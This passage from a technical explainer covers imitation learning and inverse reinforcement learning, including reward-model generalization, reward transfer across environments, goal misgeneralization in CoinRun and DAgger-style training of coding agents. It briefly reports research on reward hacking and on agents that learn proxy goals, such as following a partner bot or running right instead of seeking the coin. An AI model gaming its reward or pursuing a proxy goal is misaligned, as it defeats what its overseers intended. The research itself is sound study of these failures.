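*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges one part of this account. It compares two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit reward model uses the probability the language model gives the response, relative to its probability before training. DPO trains an implicit reward model, even if no one uses it to score responses.

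Implicit models often rank responses less accurately, but not because they have to learn to write good responses in order to recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. With a modest margin between the scores, that factor is 2.7. A model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly could then rank perfectly and still have a chance below three in a billion.

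An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit each point once, confirmed this. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is hard in general. After training, the implicit model generated no correct cycles, but it identified the correct cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

Razin and colleagues trace the implicit model's weakness to its dependence on particular words. Raising the probability of "I agree" can lower the probability of words that could appear in its place, such as those in "Yes, absolutely". Training on the first phrase can therefore reduce the score of the second, although they mean the same thing. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the text, which is likely to be similar for both phrases.

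In a test of this kind, both models ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model still scored 100% and the implicit one about 2%. The differences were smaller for models trained on general chat data:

| Test responses | Explicit model's accuracy | Implicit model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
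| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

A separate reward model does not always generalize better, as the last row shows. In a second experiment, both models were trained on mathematics and scored only slightly above 50% on unrelated subjects.

This evidence weakens the hypothesis from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* without refuting it. Swamy and colleagues had also found that explicit models rank more accurately and counted this as support for their view, but sensitivity to particular words now seems a better explanation. It might also explain part of the difference between the policies, since DPO has the same weakness. But Razin and colleagues measured rankings, and accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why two-stage training produces better policies.

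The two-word experiment is harder to explain by word sensitivity alone. Razin and colleagues' theorem about failure on new words applies even to one-token responses, so shortening responses should not remove the problem. However, two-word summaries may reuse training words more often, which neither group tested. The hypothesis seems to be a plausible account of summarization but not a general rule.

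The Hamiltonian example also shows the limits of a good checker. Even with a perfect reward for cycles, a learner gets no reward until it finds a cycle, and the trained model found none. Learning a simple reward may take fewer demonstrations than learning a policy, but the learner must then search for behavior that earns the reward.

When experts solve the same task in different ways, the policy can be harder to learn even if the reward is simple. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which pairs a robot's policy with a learned checker, summarizes a theoretical comparison for this case. With N as the amount of data, the checker's error shrinks as 1/N and the cloned policy's as 1/√N, so a tenfold reduction takes 10 times as much data for the checker and 100 times as much for the cloned policy. The checker's bound also includes a factor of T, which can cancel its advantage when there are few demonstrations.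 The comparison assumes that the expert data include rewards, which most sets of demonstrations lack.

### Learning only what the expert's actions are worth

Viano and colleagues consider a third quantity, the expert's action value Q_E, which is the value of taking an action and then letting the expert take over. Q_E contains more information than the reward because it also reflects where actions lead, but it can contain less than the policy because it doesn't identify which of two equally good actions the expert prefers.

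Suppose a driver passes parked vans on the left or right depending on the pattern of clouds. A network has to learn the rule linking clouds to sides to reproduce the driver's policy, but it can represent Q_E by learning only that passing on either side is safe and hitting the van is not.

Viano and colleagues construct an extreme version. In each task, the expert uses a rule based on n bits of irrelevant background to choose between two equally good initial actions. Any set of policies that works for all the possible rules needs a complexity of at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits, which is more than a million for n = 20. But weighted sums of two functions can represent every expert's values. The example is deliberately artificial. Always choosing the first action is optimal in every task, so the example shows how hard it can be to represent the expert exactly rather than how hard it is to act well.

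Swamy and colleagues seem to disagree, arguing that action values are no easier to learn than the policy. They consider soft-optimal policies, where the formula π = e^((Q − V)/λ) converts one into the other. Viano and colleagues let experts break ties in any way, so the policy can contain details that the values omit. In the maze, where there are no ties, Q_E requires a separate number for every square and direction and lacks the reward's simplicity.

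If the expert always acts optimally, learning values never requires a larger set of candidates than learning a policy. An engineer can turn each candidate policy into a candidate value function by assigning the maximum value to every action the policy might choose and zero to the rest. This works even though these are not the true values.

The construction can fail when the expert makes mistakes. For example, an expert might take an action worth 1 in 90% of steps and an action worth 0 in the other 10%. The construction gives both actions the same value, so a learner that relies on it chooses each half the time. The learner earns 0.5 per step and the expert earns 0.9, so the learner falls 40 points behind over 100 steps.

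### OVI, one step at a time

To learn from values without ever observing a reward, Viano and colleagues use on-policy action-value matching, the live-expert game described earlier. Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), trains a separate rule for each step of the episode. For the lane-keeping car, it works as follows:

1. The car starts many episodes, and the expert gives the right action in each starting state.
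2. The learner's rule for the first step begins by choosing every action with equal probability.
3. A discriminator looks through the candidate value functions for the one under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the most.
4. The learner multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where Q is the chosen function and η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
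5. After many rounds of steps 3 and 4 on the same labels, the algorithm averages the rules from all rounds and fixes the result as the rule for the first step.
6. The car uses this rule to reach the second step of new episodes, the expert labels the states it finds there, and the procedure repeats until every step has a rule.

Suppose the car can pass a van on the left, pass it on the right or drive straight into it, and the chosen value function assigns these actions values of 1, 1 and 0. The expert always passes on the left. The first rule drives into the van a third of the time. With η = 1, one update reduces this to 15.5%, and five updates reduce it to 0.3%. The rule still passes on each side equally often, which does no harm if both sides are equally safe. DAgger would use further training to learn the expert's preference for the left.

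Finalizing the rule for each step before training the next keeps the learner's states from shifting during training. The states at step 10 depend only on the rules for steps 1 to 9, which are already final, so the learner can train on a fixed set of labels.

Let A be the number of actions, R the most reward an episode can give, |Q| the number of candidate value functions, and δ the permitted probability of failure. To bring the imitation gap below a target g, OVI needs on the order of:

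T⁵R⁴ · log A · log(|Q|/δ) / g⁴ live labels

Importantly, neither the number of states nor the number of possible expert policies appears in the formula, but the bound is very loose. With T = 10, four actions, a million candidate functions, R = 1, g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 23 billion labels, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

A variant called OVI+ reuses labels, which reduces the number needed to order T³R² log(|Q|/δ)/g², or about 1.7 million in the same example. But the number of practice drives it needs still grows with 1/g⁴. Both versions depend more heavily on the horizon than cloning and DAgger do when the learner can represent the expert's policy.

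### Why recordings are not enough

Without live queries, knowing that the expert's values belong to a small set may not help at all. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions. Any method that uses only recordings needs on the order of X/g expert trajectories in the worst case, where X is roughly the number of states. For 1,000 states and g = 0.1, that is about 10,000 trajectories. OVI can solve these tasks with one well-chosen question about a state that the expert never visits.

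As in the three-state tasks described earlier, the recordings don't show what happens after actions that look as good as the expert's but that the expert never takes. Cloning avoids those actions only by learning the expert's particular choices, which takes more data as the number of states grows.

Representing the reward alone is not enough even with live queries, as the earlier two-step example showed. The table summarizes what is possible for tasks with more than one step when the learner doesn't know how the environment works:

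| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | Live queries |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Can require data for every state | Can require data for every state |
| The expert's action values | Can require data for every state | Enough, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Enough, with cloning | Enough, with DAgger |

The first row is consistent with the maze example, because the learner there had a map. But it limits the simplicity argument to environments that the learner already knows, such as the road network in Google Maps, or can learn easily. In other environments, the learner can end up spending the effort it saves by learning a simple reward from the expert on learning the environment instead.

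The second row also has an exception. SPOIL, the offline value-based method by Moulin and colleagues, can succeed when it can represent only the expert's values, provided that the expert acts optimally and its recordings cover every state the learner might reach. Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to meet.

### Shrinking the learner

To test whether values are easier to represent in practice, Viano and colleagues trained experts on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each expert's network had two layers of 64 units. The learners' networks had the same number of layers, but between 2 and 64 units in each. The four methods covered every combination of the two choices:

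| | Recordings only | Live expert |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the policy | Cloning | DAgger |
| Learns values | SPOIL | OVI |

The offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and the live ones received 10 rounds of labels on the learner's own drives. Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks with 64 units per layer, but got worse as the networks shrank. Averaged over 50 runs, OVI did best over the whole range of sizes and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI. Neither live labels alone nor learned values alone kept performance high in the smallest networks.

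This is good evidence for using both together, but the tasks were small, and these experiments used a version of OVI with one network for all steps instead of a separate rule for each. Also, simple controllers can balance a pole, so a tiny network can probably represent a good policy even if it can't represent the expert's. It is less clear how OVI would perform on a task where every good policy is complicated.

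In another simulation, Viano and colleagues compared OVI and DAgger on a task with an enormous number of equally good policies. OVI reached the expert's total reward much sooner, but only DAgger's trajectories became steadily more like the expert's. This difference matters to a team that wants a simulated driver to behave like a particular person, but not to one that only needs the car to arrive safely.

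## Whether a learned reward survives a changed environment

Most of the experiments so far tested the learner in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. After deployment, a car may get new tires, roadworks may close a lane, and the destination may move. A cloned policy was learned only for the old environment, but a learner with a reward can train again in the new one and learn a new policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) accordingly calls inverse reinforcement learning the more generalizable alternative to cloning, but adds that several rewards can explain the same behavior. Those rewards can lead to very different behavior once the environment changes.

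### Two rewards for one road

Suppose a remote-controlled car can be at the start, the middle or the goal. The right button moves it one position toward the goal. The left button moves it one position back, or leaves it in place if it is at the start. The true reward is −1 for each step that begins with the car away from the goal. The expert presses right twice, for a total reward of −2.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a term to the reward for moving from s to s':

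shaped reward = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the potentials along a drive cancel except at its two ends, so a detour gains nothing from them. This technique is called potential-based shaping. The imaginary café reward from the discussion of discount factors was an example, with a potential of 1,000 at the café.

For the three-position road, take γ = 1 and potentials of −2 at the start, −1 in the middle and 0 at the goal:

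| Position and button | Next position | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, right | Middle | −1 | −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 |
| Start, left | Start | −1 | −1 − 2 + 2 = −1 |
| Middle, right | Goal | −1 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 |
| Middle, left | Start | −1 | −1 − 2 + 1 = −2 |

Pressing right is best under both rewards, so recordings of the expert can't tell them apart.

Now suppose a mechanic swaps the wires, so the left button moves the car forward. A learner with the true reward tries both buttons, learns to press left twice, and loses 2 points. Another learner has stored the shaped reward for each position and button, which is little more than a copy of the expert's policy. Under that reward, driving to the goal loses 3 points and pressing right loses none, so the learner presses right forever. The car never leaves the start, and over 100 steps the learner loses 100 points of true reward.

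Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy π. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward explains the policy and gives the states those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average v of the next state)

With three states and two actions in each, the reward consists of six numbers. The policy determines three of them, since the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other three stay undetermined no matter how many recordings the engineer collects.

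GAIL's discriminator is a particularly poor reward to reuse. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it gives every action the same reward once the learner matches the expert, so a new policy can't learn anything from it. Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because the discriminator then scores the differences between the expert and one particular learner.

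### A reward that depends only on the state

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to produce a reward that engineers can reuse. In AIRL, D is the probability that a step came from the expert, the reverse of the convention used for GAIL above:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

When the learner matches the expert and D is 1/2 everywhere, e^f equals π(a | s), so f isn't constant and still contains information about the expert. If f could be any function of state and action, it would be the logarithm of the expert's policy and would fail in the same way as the shaped table. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward g, which depends only on the state, and a shaping term made from h. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h. On the three-position road, g would be the true reward and h would account for the potentials.

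Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. An environment where a car always alternates between odd and even squares, for example, fails the last condition. Adding 1 to the reward of every odd square and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every even one would not change the car's behavior in that environment, but it might make the car park on an odd square in a new environment where it could stand still.

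AIRL was tested in two changed environments. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go left around a wall during training and right during testing. The point reached the goal consistently only when AIRL used a state-only reward. With the other learned rewards, it followed its old path, which was now blocked.

In the second test, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs:

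| What they carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy trained with GAIL | −58.8 |
| State-only reward from an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy on the disabled ant, while the GAIL policy had no practice on it. But the older method failed too, even though it also trained a new policy.

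Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. On an unchanged HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. HalfCheetah's true reward penalizes large actions, which may explain the gap. Similarly, a state-only reward can't penalize jerky steering unless the engineer includes recent steering angles in the state.

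### Watching the expert in several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve the ambiguity without restricting the reward. On the three-position road, an expert with the swapped buttons would press left, which the shaped table scores as a mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when shaping the true reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second can produce the same wrong reward, because that reward then explains both experts' behavior.

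*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to more than two experts and to environments whose dynamics the engineer knows only approximately. However, all these guarantees require the experts to share the same reward, and none of them covers states that the experts can't reach in any of the environments.

A small difference between two environments may not help identify the reward when the number of recordings is finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with a good state and a bad one. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action slightly changes the probability of reaching the good state. The two environments meet the condition for identifying the reward, yet the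 opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter more, a policy trained on that reversed reward scores about 4.8 below the best policy, on a scale where staying in the good state forever would earn 10.

They measure how different two environments are by an angle θ. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect behavior form a flat space, like a plane. If two such planes are nearly parallel, a badly wrong reward can lie close to both. Suppose the experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward. The loss in any new environment is then at most:

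ε / (c · sin²(θ/2))

The constant c depends on the task. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 90 times larger. The bound can also be very loose because c can be very small. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid where wind pushed the learner off course. They learned a reward from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then used it to train new policies for a south wind and for changed controls. The reward transferred better as the training winds got stronger and the two training environments became more different.

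A reward learned in one environment can still transfer if the new environment is similar enough. When no other information is available, the engineer needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three, including two with clear drawbacks. One is to use whichever fitting reward the algorithm finds, as many algorithms do, but this often generalizes badly. Another is to minimize the worst loss over all fitting rewards within some limits, but the resulting policy may be too conservative and hard to compute.

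Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over many rewards. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best on average across these rewards is also the best policy for their average. They derive a formula for this average that doesn't favor some expert policies over others before the recordings are taken into account. The average is a sensible default, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wants.

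Transfer also depends on how the learner uses its reward estimate. The usual approach estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the two steps together, which cancels the first-order effect of errors from the old environment. An error of 0.1, for example, might then have an effect of order 0.01 instead of 0.1. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator supported this advantage over the usual approach. The method reduces estimation error, but it can't supply information that is missing from the demonstrations.

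### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If an engineer can easily change the environment, for example by moving objects or changing the friction in a simulator, it makes sense to choose the environments that reveal the most about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly selects the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

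For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that, after enough initial demonstrations, the loss in a new environment is at most of order:

D/N + bias

D grows at least as fast as the square of the number of independent reward weights that the available environments can reveal. Doubling the number of demonstrations N halves the first term but leaves the bias unchanged. The bias comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect the expert's behavior in any training environment, so only adding a different kind of environment can reduce it.

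They then compared methods on small random tasks, with ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Training environments evenly different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
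| One policy imitating experts in many environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Learned reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned reward, chosen environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

The first two rows contradict the textbook claim. A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, even though the learner could train a new policy on that reward in each test environment. The learned reward could be any function of state and action, so it may have been a shaped version of the true reward. A state-only reward like AIRL's might have transferred better, but the experiment did not include one.

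When the environments differed from one another by similar amounts, most of the improvement came from having several of them, and even a single policy imitating experts across environments did well. Choosing the environments helped most when some were nearly redundant and others unusual. The bottom row comes from a version that skipped the initial round of demonstrations. The version with the guarantee did almost as well, with 2.9 and 13.6.

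In another test, the method chose among 100 random mazes. It did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. Demonstrations in these mazes were useful even though the expert could not succeed, because its random wandering showed that none of the other reachable squares was worth more than the rest.

### Rewards that fail a new policy

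A learned reward can fail to train a new policy even if the environment stays the same. During training, the reward only has to guide one policy, which improves alongside it. A new policy starts with different mistakes and may reach states where the reward is wrong.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them from scratch. The rewards were learned from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories, not from demonstrations, but the same problem can arise with inverse reinforcement learning.

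On HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer during reward learning improved its score but worsened the new policies trained on the learned reward. With 8 million training steps, most of the compared trajectories showed good running, while with 1 million they varied more in quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained on mostly good running had too few examples of how to get from bad running to good, so it guided untrained policies poorly.

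A different failure occurred in a grid with two rooms. The true reward favored staying in the inside room, and the original policy rarely left it. The reward model therefore had few examples from outside and sometimes assigned high rewards there by mistake. Some of the new policies moved toward those rewards and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

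*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for rewards that engineers write by hand and then correct with feedback. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the one used during the repair.

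Before relying on a learned reward in a new environment, an engineer can freeze it and use it to train several new policies in the original environment. If those policies fail on a separate task measure, such as time spent in the lane, the reward isn't ready to transfer.

### When the goal and a proxy coincide

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain every demonstration equally well. A cloned policy may learn to run right, and inverse reinforcement learning may infer a reward for reaching the right-hand end. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help distinguish the two goals. Even one demonstration in which the expert stops at a coin in the middle of a level would be strong evidence that the goal is the coin.

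Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a policy learns the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting targets in the right order. A partner bot often showed it the order during training, and the agent learned to follow the partner. This strategy fails when the partner visits the targets in the worst order.

This problem is called goal misgeneralization. If the engineer has the correct reward, more practice in the changed environment can fix the problem. But if the learner inferred the reward from demonstrations that fit the goal and the proxy equally well, more practice may only make it better at pursuing the proxy.

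### Asking for help in the changed environment

Labels from a live expert can distinguish the two goals, but only in states where the goals call for different actions. If the coin is halfway through a level, moving right is correct under both goals until the player reaches the coin, so labels from the first half don't help distinguish them.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied when an agent should ask for help. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on levels with a coin at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the first agent's action for that step.

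Under the simplest rules, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain. This worked better than no help, but the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It had learned to run right with confidence, so its uncertainty was a poor predictor of its mistakes.

An anomaly detector did better than the uncertainty rules, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random times did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the uncertainty rules, probably because some requests came early enough to prevent the mistake.

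To find out how much better asking could get, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the changed levels:

| Input to the rule | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both rules did far better than random requests, but the second had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay, rather than in response to the coin. This is probably because the agent's features did not represent the coin. During training, the agent could succeed without distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

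The mentor's answers did not change the agent's policy, so this did not test DAgger, which might reduce the need for help over time. But if the agent's features leave out the coin, retraining only the final layer won't help, and the engineer has to retrain the whole network. The results also support labeling a random state from each drive, as STAGGER does, over asking only when the learner is uncertain.

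In a larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 2,600 policies for deciding whether the agent or the expert should be in control. They used 23 methods in 19 environments, and the agent could not practice with the expert before the test. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of the best possible policy.

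Danesh and colleagues found a way for engineers to compare policies for asking an expert for help before paying for the expert's time. They trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few of the training tasks and used the normal agent as its expert. Policies that worked well for this pair were good candidates for the real test.

### Matching the method to the change

| What changes | Method to try | What it requires |
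|---|---|---|
| Very little | Keep the clone | A test drive in the new environment |
| Layout or dynamics, when the goal depends only on the state | A state-only learned reward | A map of the new environment, or practice there |
| Dynamics, when the reward also depends on actions | A reward learned in several different environments | Experts with the same goal in each environment |
| Goal placement, when the demonstrations separated the goal from its proxies | A learned reward | Inputs that show where the goal is, and practice |
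| Goal placement, when the goal and a proxy always coincided | A live expert, or new demonstrations | Examples where the goal and the proxy call for different actions |

If the environment will change only once, a few hours of corrections may take less effort than learning a reward that transfers. If it changes often, a good reward can save the expert from giving new corrections each time, though the learner still has to practice or plan again after every change.

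## The same choice in training language-model agents

A language-model agent fixes a software bug in turns. In each turn, it writes reasoning and a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and the computer returns the result. The model then reads everything so far and writes the next turn. In the terms used for the car, the state is the whole history of text and tool results, the action is one turn, and the horizon T is the number of turns, which can reach 80 on a hard bug.

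Errors can compound for language-model agents much as they do in driving. An agent that looks for a bug in the wrong file can go back, but the mistake stays in its history and influences what it writes next. Because the agent also reads its own past actions, it can repeat them, like the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. Small models do get stuck in loops, for example reading the same files piece by piece until they run out of turns.

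In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far cloned agents drift from their expert. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten bug-fixing tasks, turned each history into a list of numbers, and compared the learner's histories with the expert's at every turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The distance between two samples of the expert's runs stayed low. This is good evidence of covariate shift, but it doesn't show how many tasks the agents fail because of the drift.

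### A stronger model as the expert

The expert is usually a stronger language model, which is available at any hour and doesn't tire. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) collected expert labels for every turn of 512 runs in each of five rounds. At about 40 turns per run, that would be roughly 100,000 labels, which would take a person about 1,700 hours at one minute each.

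Under Li and Zhang's rule, live labels are better when they cost less than R/μ times as much as recorded ones. An expert model costs about the same to run on the learner's history as on its own, so the price ratio is close to 1. Live labels should therefore be better unless a single mistake can ruin the whole task. This argument is rough because the rule assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, and a small model probably can't represent a large one exactly.

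### The learner starts and the expert finishes

Lauffer and colleagues call their method on-policy expert corrections:

1. The learner works on a task until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30.
2. The expert receives the full history and finishes the task. Nobody tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. Unit tests check the resulting code, and the engineer discards every run that fails.
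4. The engineer trains the learner on the expert's turns only.

In one run, the learner spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

Like this method, AggreVaTe lets the expert finish what the learner started, but it learns the cost of each action instead of copying the expert's actions. Letting the expert finish makes the third step possible, because unit tests can check a finished repair but not a single action. The tests supply a reward, so the method is not pure imitation, and a team without tests may get worse results. The method also lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee.

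The larger of two learners had 32 billion parameters (32B) and had already cloned 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 that also served as the expert. The table gives its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects:

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
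| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% recipe, also training on the learner's own turns | 31.8% |
| The 40.0% recipe, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison uses similar amounts of data. The agent trained on the even mixture of 1,922 runs solved 23 more tasks than the agent trained on 2,000 expert runs, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

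The comparison with earlier systems is less clear. SWE-smith-LM-32B, a clone trained on about 5,000 expert runs, scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its published score was 40.2%. Measured against the published score, the corrected model has no advantage. At 7B, the corrected model scored 20.8% and the earlier clone 15.2%. However, the clone's published score comes from a different test setup, and the corrected model had more training data.

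Bad examples can easily cancel the gain, even when every run has passed its unit tests, as the last two rows of the table show. Training on the learner's own turns removed nearly all of the gain at 32B but made no difference at 7B. Repetitive runs made up under 4% of the data at 32B and about 8% at 7B. With those runs included, the 7B learner's score on a related benchmark fell from 13.3% before training to 11%. Lauffer and colleagues filtered out repetitive runs with a simple rule, dropping any run that repeated an identical action three times in a row or made 20 file-reading commands in a row.

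Many of the learner's early mistakes seem recoverable. On the training tasks, 62% of the runs the expert could take over succeeded, compared with 36% of the runs the learner did alone. Lauffer and colleagues also report that later takeovers produce better training data, but the evidence is weak, since takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31%, 32.4% and 32.6%, respectively.

### Scoring the learner's own words

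Instead of taking over, the expert can score what the learner wrote. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define on-policy distillation as training with an expert's guidance on trajectories that the learner generated. In its usual form, the learner writes a turn, and the expert model reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word). The training signal for each token is:

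log π_E(token | history) − log π(token | history)

If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the signal is +2.3. The average signal is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models agree.

This gives the learner much more detail than a test at the end of the task. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a learner that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the learner less likely to repeat that attempt, but doesn't show whether it got the order of operations or the arithmetic wrong.

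On-policy distillation and DAgger both train on states the learner reached, but DAgger adds the expert's own action, while the signal above only scores the learner's. With that signal, a learner that never tries the right command gets no direct example of it. Early runs by a weak learner can therefore be largely wasted, because the expert is scoring attempts that have already failed.

The method also requires the expert's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that matching the expert this way reduces the variety of the learner's output and gives unstable signals where the expert is uncertain. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method succeeds only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the expert has abilities that the learner's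 earlier training did not cover.

A high score from the expert doesn't always mean an answer is correct. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared correct and wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and the expert gave the correct answer the higher average log-probability only 35% of the time. They suggest that the expert gave higher scores to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. On-policy distillation still raised a 4B learner's average score on four competitions from 15.6% to 32.8%, while cloning raised it only to 17.3%.

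Despite these problems, the method has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that public reports on the models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 describe it or close variants.

### DAgger, one turn at a time

Li and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with two live-expert methods. The first was DAgger, which mixed the expert and the learner one turn at a time. In the second, the learner started and the expert finished, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

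The learners were Qwen3 models with 4B and 8B parameters, and the expert was a 30B Qwen3 model specialized in coding. The table gives their scores on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
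| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Learner and expert mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 at 8B, or about 17 or 18 tasks. Neither method used unit tests in training. Li and colleagues used the tests only to select the expert runs for cloning and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. For the live-expert methods, they kept every run that ended with a valid submission, whether or not the repair worked. The result is therefore better evidence for imitation alone than Lauffer and colleagues' experiment.

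The comparison with cloning is less even, because cloning had only 684 successful runs, while the other imitation methods collected 512 new runs in each of five rounds. With equal amounts of data, the 4B clone peaked at 20% on a subset of 100 tasks and then fell to 19%, while the mixed-turn learner reached 26%. Reinforcement learning used a separate set of only 293 tasks, so its low score doesn't show how well it would do with more tasks.

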